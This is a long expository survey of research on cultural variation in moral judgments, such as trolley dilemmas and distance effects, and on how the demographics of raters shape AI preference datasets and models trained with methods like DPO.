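*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago et al., 2022) repeated parts of this research in 45 countries. Across 140 laboratories, 27,502 people completed the survey in their native languages. Their average age was 26, about two-thirds were women, and most were educated. The researchers grouped the countries into the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters of the Moral Machine experiment, and two-thirds of the participants came from the Western cluster.

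The exclusion rules removed about 81% of the participants from the main analysis. The researchers left out people who answered carelessly, found the material confusing, had technical problems, were not native speakers or failed a question about the scene. They also left out anyone who already knew this kind of dilemma well, a group that made up 53% of the sample. They had planned in advance to repeat the analysis with this group included, and later ran it with no exclusions.

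The first study compared the footbridge pole dilemma with the footbridge switch dilemma. The second tested whether intention (harming someone as a means rather than as a side effect) lowers ratings more when the agent also uses personal force. Every participant judged a trolley dilemma and then a speedboat dilemma of the same type. The table gives the effects in points on a nine-point scale. In the lower half of the table, a positive number means that intention lowered ratings more with personal force than without it.

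| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drop in acceptability from personal force** | | | |
| Trolley, familiar participants excluded | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Trolley, familiar participants included | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Speedboat, familiar participants excluded | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Speedboat, familiar participants included | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| **Extra drop from intention when there is personal force** | | | |
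| Trolley, familiar participants excluded | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Trolley, familiar participants included | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Speedboat, familiar participants excluded | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.64 |
| Speedboat, familiar participants included | −0.04 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Bago and colleagues assessed the evidence with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They counted a factor above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, a factor below 1/10 as strong evidence against one, and anything between as inconclusive. The Bayes factor for personal force was above 10 in all three clusters for both dilemmas, with or without exclusions. They call the effect "likely culturally universal", though they acknowledge not including small-scale societies such as hunter-gatherers.

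Bago and colleagues analysed each cluster separately and found no stable ranking of the clusters by effect size. With familiar participants excluded, the effect was largest in the Southern cluster for the trolley and in the Eastern cluster for the speedboat. With those participants included, the three speedboat estimates were almost identical. A developer could reasonably expect raters from all three clusters to judge pushing more harshly, but could not predict from these results which cluster would show the largest effect.

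The evidence for an interaction with intention is less consistent. In the Western cluster, it was strong throughout. In the Southern cluster, it was strong for the trolley dilemma only after the researchers included people who already knew such dilemmas. In the Eastern cluster, the evidence was inconclusive until they dropped every exclusion. It then became strong for the trolley dilemma but not for the speedboat dilemma.

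Eastern participants may still distinguish between means and side effects when someone pushes, even though the study found no clear evidence that they do. The researchers calculated that they needed 21,600 people after exclusions, but the main trolley analysis had only 3,984, of whom 323 were in the Eastern cluster. The speedboat scenario may also have contributed to this result, since it was originally written for Americans.

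Including participants who would otherwise be excluded can also shrink an effect. Bago and colleagues compared the ordinary switch dilemma, where the death is a side effect, with the footbridge switch, where it is a means. After all exclusions, ratings were lower for the footbridge switch by 0.99 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.47 in the Southern and 1.46 in the Western. With everyone included, the differences fell to 0.39, 0.89 and 0.72, probably because careless and confused answers diluted them.

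Developers who filter their raters will face the same trade-off. Strict rules may produce clearer answers, but they can also change the makeup of the rater group. In this survey, 19% of Eastern participants found the material confusing, compared with 9% of Western participants, so excluding those who were confused would remove about twice as large a share of the Eastern group.

Bago and colleagues had also predicted that collectivism would strengthen the interaction between personal force and intention, reasoning that people in collectivist cultures feel guilt and shame more intensely. The planned tests were inconclusive for both dilemmas, with Bayes factors between 0.7 and 2.2 for country-level collectivism. With no participants excluded, the factor rose to 5.1 for the speedboat dilemma and 2.8 for the trolley dilemma, neither of which is strong evidence. They advise caution even about the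 higher figure because they had not planned that analysis.

The survey did not include the remote footbridge case. In its comparison of the pole and switch cases, the agent stands beside the victim both times, so the comparison measures the effect of pushing in many countries but not the effect of distance.

### Helping people far away

Judgments about a duty to help usually don't involve pushing anyone, but distance is still mixed up with other factors. A nearby helper tends to learn of the need more directly, is more likely to belong to the same group as the victim, and can usually do more good. Nagel and Waldmann (2013) identified these three factors in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, and found in five experiments that distance by itself did not influence people's sense of obligation.

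A hypothetical case can test whether distance itself changes people's judgments. A woman learns from a video call that a child needs medicine, and she can pay for it at once through her phone. The child is a stranger from her own country, and nobody else knows about the problem. In one version the child is two streets away, and in the other the child is on holiday 2,000 kilometres away. If people think she has the same duty in both versions, the weaker duty they usually feel towards distant strangers must come from something the example holds fixed, such as the child's nationality or how easily she can help.

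The helper and the means of helping can also be in different places. For example, a lifeguard may be far from a drowning swimmer but control a rescue boat right beside the swimmer. Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, studied when people treat the location of the means as morally relevant, and found that people can feel more obligated to help when the means are near the victim. In a dataset that records only how far the helper is from the victim, this could look like an effect of the helper's distance.

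In the same research, some participants judged a single case and others compared cases side by side. This choice matters for data collection because Hao and colleagues found that students made finer distinctions between potential victims when the victims were shown together. Raters who see a near victim and a distant one on the same screen may start to treat distance as important, or they may notice that it is the only difference and decide to ignore it.

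These experiments measure what people think they ought to do, so a model trained on donation records could favour nearby people even if one trained on judgments of duty did not.

*Up Close & Personal* (2022), a preprint, seems to point the other way. It reports that people judged sacrificing one person to save many less acceptable after "proximal" dilemmas than after "distal" ones. The experiment varied *psychological distance*, which can include distance in time or social relationship as well as in space, so the result is compatible with an effect of physical distance but does not isolate one.

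### Whether cultures differ in the effect of distance

There is almost no direct evidence that cultures differ in how much spatial distance itself affects moral judgment. The most relevant study, Baron and Miller (2000), compared Indian and American judgments of the duty to help near and distant people. A clear difference between two countries would not establish a general difference between cultures. It could be attributed to distance itself only if the near and distant people were otherwise alike, including in nationality and how easy they were to help.

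The larger international datasets do not show whether the effect of physical distance varies between countries. The website's 42-country trolley data show that acceptance of pushing a man off a footbridge varies, but they do not separate the effect of being near him from the effect of pushing him. Cappelen and colleagues found that people in different regions divide money differently between compatriots and foreigners, but a foreigner is usually both further away and an outsider, so distance may not explain the difference. Nagel and Waldmann found no effect of distance in their experiments, but people elsewhere might respond differently.

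There is currently little reason to expect a model trained on ratings from India to give different weight to distance than one trained on ratings from the United States. If two such models did treat distant victims differently, the raters' attitudes to foreigners or doubts about foreign aid could explain the difference as well as their views on distance itself.

### Separating the two kinds of distance in training data

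A model can learn the effect of physical distance from a dataset only if physical distance varies independently of social distance. In an invented example, raters always choose between saving a friend nearby and a stranger far away, and they choose the friend 82% of the time. Under the logistic rule, the gap in utility is 1.5. Friendship might account for 1.3 of it and nearness for 0.2, or the other way round. Both splits fit the data equally well, and adding more raters would not change that.

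The raters never chose between saving a friend far away and a stranger nearby, so the model's prediction for that case depends on how the weight is divided between friendship and nearness. If friendship has a weight of 1.3 and nearness 0.2, the gap is 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 in favour of the friend, and the model predicts that raters would save the friend 75% of the time. If the weights are swapped, it predicts that they would save the stranger 75% of the time. A fitting method that divides the weight equally between two features that always occur together would give each 0.75 and predict an even split.

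To separate the effect of nearness from that of friendship, developers would have to include the missing combinations, such as distant friends and nearby strangers. If raters chose a nearby friend over a distant friend 55% of the time, and a nearby friend over a nearby stranger 79% of the time, the data would support weights of about 0.2 for nearness and 1.3 for friendship. Nationality also has to vary separately from distance, because a foreign tourist may collapse beside you and a compatriot may be working overseas.

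The cases would also have to keep several other things equal, or vary them separately:

- the chance that help will succeed, and its cost to the helper
- how the helper learns of the need, for example by seeing it or by reading about it
- the number of other people who could help
- whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect

Developers should state these facts in each case instead of leaving raters to fill them in, and ask afterwards what the raters assumed. They would also need to test several distances, because an increase from 5 metres to 50 may not have the same effect as an increase from 50 kilometres to 5,000. They should also record whose distance from the victim they are varying. In the footbridge cases, Joe is either near the workman or away from him, while the person judging Joe could be anywhere. If a chatbot were trained on such cases,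 developers would have no reason to assume that the victim's distance from its user matters in the same way.

Comparing cultures requires many more people. Suppose researchers ask people in two countries about one victim each, either near or far. They would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the countries' distance effects. If they excluded participants at the same rate as Bago and colleagues, they would have to recruit about 16,000.

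## Who the raters of existing datasets were

Developers can't predict whether new raters would change a model unless they know whose judgments it has already learned from. Many datasets lack that information. Where researchers did record raters' backgrounds, they can also test how well background predicts ratings.

### Delphi and early feedback data

Delphi, an early system for answering moral questions, learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes this dataset as 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations, such as helping a friend (good) or helping a friend spread fake news (bad). It combines existing datasets, including ETHICS and Social Chemistry, so Delphi learned from the judgments of raters in several earlier projects.

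The paper links Delphi to a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which it describes as gathering the moral opinions of a wide variety of people. Delphi's raters were a much narrower group, reportedly mostly educated crowdworkers in the United States.

Delphi's accuracy score measures agreement with the same kind of raters who supplied its training data, so it does not show whether other people would agree with it. The training and test examples both came from the Norm Bank. Delphi matched the raters' judgments on 92.8% of the examples it had not seen before, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time.

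Early feedback data for chatbots had a similar limitation. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) describes most such datasets as geographically homogeneous and cites Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data as an example.

Rater pools can be narrow without being mostly American. Clausen and colleagues describe crowdworkers as often North American, but Davani, Díaz and colleagues write in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* that annotation workers come disproportionately from the Global South. Both could be accurate, since some researchers accept only American accounts and others recruit worldwide.

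Davani and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores correlated most strongly with majority ratings from Latin America and Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and East Asia. The researchers suggest that the recruitment of raters from the Global South may partly explain this pattern.

### Moral datasets from 2026

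For *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of situations from the Norm Bank and collected new judgments. Three people rated each of 21,977 actions from 1 to 5 for how morally acceptable it was in the situation shown. The researchers recruited raters on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, restricting the task to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Raters earned about $12 an hour.

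Park and colleagues point out that the pool still varies in age, education, politics and region. But its members are experienced crowdworkers, who may differ from other Americans and Britons in ways that data on age and country would not show.

The people who write the options can matter as well as the people who judge them. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and an alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote these options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people then judged each dilemma. They chose an added option about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written it. A dataset with only the original two options would have recorded these choices as support for one side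 or the other.

The 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* also came mainly from two countries. Americans supplied about 55% of the ratings, people from England 39%, and everyone else 7%.

All three are research datasets. Their descriptions of raters do not reveal who compared the answers used to train any commercial chatbot.

### Eight datasets with enough information

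Saakyan and colleagues searched for safety datasets that reported both where raters came from and demographics such as age and gender. They followed citations from well-known datasets and searched major conferences for the terms "culture", "dataset" and "safety". Only eight of the 1,062 candidate records qualified, which is very few for a field that trains systems used around the world. The share of safety datasets that describe their raters adequately could still be higher than 1%, because a keyword search also returns papers that contain no safety dataset.

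*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) has the most raters of the eight datasets, with 4,309 people in 21 countries. Another, PRISM, contains people's ratings of their own conversations with chatbots. None of the eight has raters who are balanced by all four of cultural background, age, gender and ethnicity.

To compare the datasets, Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. The map also groups countries that share values and history into cultural zones, even if they are not neighbours. The "Latin America" zone, for example, includes the Philippines.

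Where possible, each rater was assigned to a zone by country of birth or longest residence. A recent migrant's current country may be a poor guide to their upbringing, and crowdworkers with several nationalities may report whichever one earns them the most.

### How far cultural zone predicts a rating

Some raters are stricter than others, and some items are worse than others. A *multilevel model* estimates both at once. The basic version used by Saakyan and colleagues is

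rating = overall average + rater's severity + item's severity + remainder

In the model, raters' severities follow a bell curve whose width measures how much raters differ. The researchers then added a term that shifts every rating from a cultural zone up or down by the same amount. If zones differ in severity, the new term accounts for some of the variation between raters, and the curve narrows. In a separate test, they added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity instead.

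| Dataset | What people rated | Countries of raters | Raters | Fall in rater variance from demographics | Fall in rater variance from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | UK and US residents | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 10 or more | 379 | 4.4%* | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 10 or more | 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% |
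| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | US, India | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10 or more | 505 | 10.5%* | 1.7%* |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | 21 | 4,300 | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxicity of comments | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, UK, US | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.4%* |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Philippines, Turkey, US, Vietnam | 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

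\* The added information did not significantly improve the model's fit.

Cultural zone significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets and reduced the variance between raters by 5.1% on average. In NLPositionality, one of the two exceptions, 97% of raters belonged to a single zone, so the test had little chance of finding a difference.

The average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, and the other seven datasets average about 3%. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so some of the apparent difference between raters could come from the images.

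Even a 5% reduction is small. If the difference between two equally large groups accounts for 5% of the variance between raters, the groups' averages are about 0.45 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen rater from the stricter group will then be stricter than a randomly chosen rater from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same.

Cultural zone also improved the fit in six datasets when the model already included demographics, and reduced the remaining variance by 4.6% on average. The six datasets were the same as before, except that CREHate replaced DIVE. The demographic information in D3CODE did not include ethnicity, so zone may have captured some of ethnicity's effect there.

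Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether demographic differences vary by zone, for instance whether age matters more in one culture than in another. They found clear evidence of this only in D3CODE, which has the most ratings and is the only dataset with age and gender balanced within each culture. The other datasets may have been too small or too unbalanced to reveal the effect.

### The estimate that 10% of items would be missed

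A model that shifts all of a zone's ratings by the same amount cannot identify which items cultures disagree on. To find these items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that raters from only one quadrant would consider unsafe. If a developer recruited nobody from that quadrant, the other raters would label the item safe.

They used a quadrant's ratings for an item only if at least three of its members had rated it. They also tried to exclude cases where those raters all shared a gender, age group or ethnicity, but had to drop the ethnicity condition for some datasets. For most datasets with graded scales, they counted any rating above "completely safe" as a vote for unsafe.

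Three or four votes are too few to show reliably what a whole quadrant thinks, so the researchers calculated the probability that most of a quadrant would call the item unsafe, starting from the assumption that every possible share of unsafe votes was equally likely. They multiplied this by the probability that each of the other quadrants would call it safe. An item counted as *culturally sensitive* if the result was above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant.

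One commenter in D3CODE begins with "Disgusting!" and asks how long the Roman Catholic Church will take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found the comment offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The probability that a majority would find it offensive is 98.4% in the traditional quadrant and 0.2% in the secular one. The score for these two quadrants is 0.984 × 0.998 = 0.98, well above the threshold.

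In the four datasets with the most usable items, 10.9% to 13.9% of those items met the definition. The estimate of roughly 10% comes from these figures. The other two datasets in this analysis had only 66 and 9 usable items.

The estimate depends on the threshold. Suppose only two quadrants have enough raters, with three each. All three raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe, but only one in the other does. The score is about 0.64, so the item counts as culturally sensitive even though changing two votes would make the quadrants agree completely. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the overall rate fell to about 3%. Randomly reassigning raters to quadrants and repeating the calculation would show how many items would be flagged by chance alone.

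The 10% is a share of all usable items, including those that every quadrant considered safe, although the researchers sometimes describe it as a false negative rate or as a share of unsafe items. A pool that lacks one quadrant would also miss less than the full 10%. In D3CODE, a pool without the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 289 of 4,453 items (6.5%), while one without the secular, survival quadrant would miss only 12 (0.3%). However, the 10% excludes items that two quadrants consider unsafe and two consider safe, and a pool drawn from a single quadrant could miss those too.

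Calling these items wrongly labelled safe assumes that one group's objection is enough to make content unsafe. A comment in CREHate praises Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant considered it harmful, compared with one of five from the secular, survival quadrant.

Collecting ratings from every quadrant is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the missing verdicts. On D3CODE, none of four fairly small models reliably did better than calling every item unsafe. Two models they trained to recognise culturally sensitive items did somewhat better, though only one significantly beat its baseline. Developers might use such a model to decide which items need a more varied set of raters.

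### Moral values as predictors

A person's country is a rough guide to their values, which researchers can also measure directly. Davani and colleagues had each of their 4,309 participants rate the offensiveness of 40 English comments on a five-point scale. The participants then answered a 36-item questionnaire that measures six moral concerns, each scored from 1 to 5: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, *D3CODE* and part of the analysis by Saakyan and colleagues all use these ratings, so they are not three independent sources of evidence.

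The researchers recruited at least 500 people in each of eight regions and limited the share of men, women and young adults, but the pools still differed by country. In Ghana, 74% of participants were aged 18 to 30, compared with 14% in China. South Korea had only 43 participants. Everyone had to report a high level of English, which excludes far more people in Vietnam than in Australia.

Participants from Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest average offensiveness ratings (1.19 and 1.13), and those from Oceania and East Asia gave the lowest (both 0.80). The differences remained after separate adjustments for age, gender and social status. They were smaller, but still significant, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language. Developers could therefore reduce some of the cultural variation in ratings by writing more precise instructions.

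Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, far more than differences between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%). Country and region together account for about 8% of the variation between people. Cappelen and colleagues found a very similar share when they asked people in 60 countries to divide money.

The 39.5% figure cannot establish Davani and colleagues' conclusion that moral values matter far more than geography, because it includes every lasting difference between individuals, even a habit of choosing high or low numbers. The measured effects of moral values were small. A participant who scored one point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Both are well below the 0.39-point gap between the Arab and East Asian averages.

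Davani and colleagues also argue that a person's own values matter more than their country's, because a country's average care score did not significantly predict ratings. But the estimated effect of the country average was larger than that of a person's own values, at 0.27 points (p = 0.087). With only 21 countries, the study could easily have missed a real country-level effect.

*D3CODE* casts further doubt on the claim that values matter more. Davani and colleagues sorted the same participants into eight groups by region and six by moral profile, then measured whether members of each group agreed with one another more than with outsiders. Members did so in seven of the regional groups, but the results for the moral groups were mixed. The moral group whose members gave little weight to purity had the most distinctive views of any group, but in two of the moral groups people agreed less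 with one another than with outsiders.

How much raters value care and purity helps predict whether they find a comment offensive, and it accounts for part of the difference between regions. Recording raters' values as well as their countries would give developers useful information but leave most individual variation unexplained.

### Why groups can look alike and still disagree

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* seems to show that raters' backgrounds hardly affect their judgments. When its raters judged requests for advice, those from the United States, England and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic of two actions 42% of the time. Across the four traits in the study, the largest gap between the three groups was four percentage points. Men and women differed by at most two points. The largest gap between age groups was six points, for empathy.

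This result applies mainly to two similar countries. It also comes from averages over many scenarios. The researchers generated some that favoured the trait and some that opposed it, so groups with quite different views could still have similar averages.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two groups each rate the same 100 comments. On 90 of them, 30% of each group objects. On five, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second object, and on the last five the percentages are reversed. Both groups object 32% of the time, so neither a table of averages nor a model that adds a constant shift for each group would show a difference. But the groups' majority labels differ on ten of the 100 comments.

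Something similar may happen with real comments. Davani and colleagues found that participants disagreed most about comments that named social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people. A comment complaining about transgender athletes was offensive to most participants in Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions. This split does not follow a simple division between the West and the rest of the world. The example is weak evidence by itself, however, because a region's result for one comment could come from as few as three people.

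Disagreement within groups is also large. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among raters from sub-Saharan Africa was 0.14, and their agreement with people from other regions was 0.10. The regional difference is real, but even raters from the same region agreed little more than chance would predict. The researchers chose many comments likely to divide people, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

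MM-SCALE's raters were a narrower group, but they also disagreed with one another. Park and colleagues took pairs of actions in the same pictured situation and checked whether one rater ranked them in the same order as the other two did. The rankings matched about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement must come from haste or misreading, but the raters clearly did not share a single moral view, even though they had the same nationality and language.

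The choice of raters can therefore matter even when the average difference between groups is small. Adding raters from another culture may leave most labels unchanged but reverse some of those on religion or sexuality. If only a few people rate each item, replacing them with others from the same country could also reverse many labels. Developers need more raters per item to distinguish cultural differences from differences between individuals.

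Most of this evidence concerns offensive or unsafe content. None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed asked raters whose life to save, and the study of dispositions used everyday requests for advice. Culture might predict judgments about sacrifice less well, because they depend less on local history and language than judgments about whether a comment insults a religion. It might instead predict them better, since random samples of Americans and Chinese differed widely on whether to flip the switch. A developer cannot assume that the 5% figure for offensive and unsafe content would hold for life-and-death choices.

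## Training experiments that change the raters or how they are counted

Raters' backgrounds partly predict their ratings, but they may not affect a model trained on those ratings. The strongest test is to train two copies of the same model on ratings of the same items, with the same method and amount of data, changing only the raters. Any systematic difference between the copies must then come from the raters. Comparing two companies' chatbots can't isolate the raters' effect, because the chatbots also differ in size, training text and developers' instructions.

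Two copies trained on different people's ratings will differ a little even if both groups hold the same views overall, because individuals vary. Researchers can measure this baseline difference by splitting one group at random and training a copy on each half. The gap between an American-trained copy and a Chinese-trained copy is evidence of a difference between the groups only if it is larger than the gaps between copies trained on random halves.

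### Women and men, liberals and conservatives, White and Black raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people through the crowdwork site Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five answers from a chatbot without safety filters and rated every answer on scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the questions to the chatbot were about gender. To vary the answers, the researchers sometimes told the chatbot to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality.

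Ali and colleagues write that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservative raters' emotional-awareness ratings were reportedly 27% higher than liberal raters', and Black raters' were 44% higher than White raters'. The regression tables in the paper's extended version (2025) show that these percentages are changes in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 40% of White raters agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that about 49% of Black raters agreed. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five scales.

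The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black people. In each comparison, both groups contributed equally many ratings. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It gives each answer y a score,

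s(y) = log(probability of y under the tuned model / probability of y under the original model)

An answer's score rises when tuning makes the answer more likely. Training adjusts the model until the logistic rule, applied to the difference between two answers' scores, predicts which answer the raters rated higher.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and recorded whether each answer showed emotional awareness. Averaged over the seven models, the copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's (p = 0.002). For emotional awareness, the copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' (p = 0.010), and the copies trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' (p = 0.001). A difference of 0.049 means about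 five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred.

These results suggest that the makeup of a rater pool affects what the model learns. But in each comparison all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, so they are not seven independent tests. The pool included 138 Black raters, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness for answers from a collection of 1,761. If answers were assigned to raters at random, only about a third of those in the Black raters' data would also appear in an equally large set from White raters. The two groups would then have judged mostly different answers that were similar only on average.

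A few unusual raters, or an unusual batch of answers, could therefore have pushed all seven models in the same direction. The reported p-values account for variation within and between models but not for this possibility. Such an effect is fairly likely because raters within each group disagreed a lot. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Splitting the raters at random would show how much of a 0.05 gap to expect from chance.

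### How much the counting method mattered

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how they used the ratings. The table compares the effects of both kinds of change.

| Change | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White people's ratings instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
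| All ratings instead of their average | Toxicity | −0.013 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| All ratings instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | −0.203 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes or no | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | Toxicity | −0.139 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Emotional awareness | +0.055 |

Training on all the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models. Using a majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and using only the answers that every rater agreed on lowered it by 0.039. Choosing between all ratings and a majority vote changed toxicity more than twice as much as choosing between female and male raters.

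The choice of raters seems to matter more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the gap between the liberal-trained and conservative-trained copies was 0.049, more than half that amount. For toxicity, the gap between the copies trained on women's and men's ratings was only about a seventh of the effect of training.

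Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information, and that discarding it makes models less safe. The amount of data may explain part of the result. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, while taking a majority vote left 1,761. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so keeping only the unanimous ones probably left fewer than 300. But averaging, which also leaves one label per answer, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating.

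The majority vote may have done worse than averaging because of ties. Three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings. When that happened, the researchers chose one at random, so the "majority" label was one person's opinion. This would explain why the majority vote did about as well as using a single rater for every answer, which lowered toxicity by 0.146. With ten or more raters per answer, majority voting might do much better.

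A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model represents the minority better. A model trained on all the ratings still gives everyone the same answer, and that answer may be no closer to the minority's view.

### Why higher ratings led to lower scores

Conservative raters found the answers more emotionally aware than liberal raters did, and Black raters found them more emotionally aware than White raters did. Yet the models trained on conservative and Black raters' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness than their liberal and White counterparts. Ali and colleagues attribute the gaps between models to fundamental differences in how the groups evaluate harm and emotional quality, but they do not explain why the models' scores ran in the opposite direction from the ratings.

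DPO is probably part of the explanation, because it uses only the order of two ratings. In the terms used earlier for social distance, it can learn a group's slope but not its level. Suppose White raters give two answers a 2 and a 4, and Black raters give the same answers a 3 and a 5. Both groups prefer the second answer, so both produce the same training pair, and the Black raters' extra point is lost.

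This removes the reason to expect models trained on generous raters' ratings to score higher, but it doesn't explain why they scored lower. Generous raters may often have given two answers the same high rating, which would have left fewer usable pairs or less clear ones. Or the groups may have ranked the answers differently, and GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may have been closer to the liberal and White raters' rankings. In that case, a model trained on Black raters' preferences might seem more emotionally aware to Black users and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. Chance could also account for some of the gap.

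People from both groups would have to rate both models' answers to settle this. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but two experts can't represent all the groups involved, so the check can't show whether the judge favours one group's standards.

Women rated the answers as more toxic overall, but that alone could not have made the models trained on their ratings less toxic. Women must also have ordered the answers differently from men, or drawn sharper distinctions between them, unless the gap between the models arose by chance.

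The study has other limits as evidence about moral trade-offs. Both countries are Western, and the researchers did not train separate models on American and German ratings. The models were small, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and two of them scored no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge. No rater judged a moral dilemma, so the results don't show whether changing the raters would change how much weight a model gives one life relative to another.

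### Models that do not predict their own raters best

Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) found in *Whose Preferences?* that a model trained on a group's judgments often predicts that group no better than a model trained on other people's judgments, though it presumably should if the group's views reach the model. Their raters read pairs of comments, many of them toxic, that differed mainly in the group mentioned, such as one religion or another. They judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers collected 20 judgments from each of 1,000 crowdworkers and added an older set of labels for 6,902 pairs.

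The researchers trained separate classifiers on labels from groups defined by sex, race, age and politics, repeating this over 20 random splits into training and test data. Accuracy differed significantly with the sex, race and age of the raters whose labels were used for training. But a classifier trained on White raters predicted non-White raters' labels more accurately than one trained on non-White raters (58.4% to 55.6%, where guessing would give 50%). Similarly, a classifier trained on raters under 38 predicted older raters' labels more accurately than one trained on older raters (62.9% to 59.1%).

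Agis Lerner and colleagues suggest that differences in the amount of data and in disagreement within groups may have contributed. For example, if non-White raters supplied fewer labels, a classifier could have learned the task better from the White raters' larger dataset, and that could outweigh any difference in values. This is a good reason to use equal-sized groups, as Ali and colleagues did.

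Most of the older data recorded what raters thought the average American would say, so the researchers trained their classifiers on those guesses. Two raters who share an opinion can still have different ideas of the average American. When the researchers compared raters' own opinions with their guesses, the difference between older and younger raters changed direction. A model trained on such guesses may learn what groups believe about public opinion rather than their moral views.

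### Who chooses the model and who is satisfied with it

Developers use human ratings both to train models and to choose between finished ones. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated how that choice depends on who makes it. Their data cover 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote an opening message, often about their values or a controversial topic, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

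In each simulation, the researchers drew a panel from their American or British sample and picked the model that the panel rated highest on average. They then measured how well that model suited the wider population, using its average rating and how often people liked it best of the models they saw. Some panels were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others were made up of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

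Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American data, panels of men generally made worse choices for the whole population than representative panels of the same size. White panels' choices suited the population as a whole at least as well as those of representative panels, but left non-White people worse off. The population average would have hidden this, because most Americans are White.

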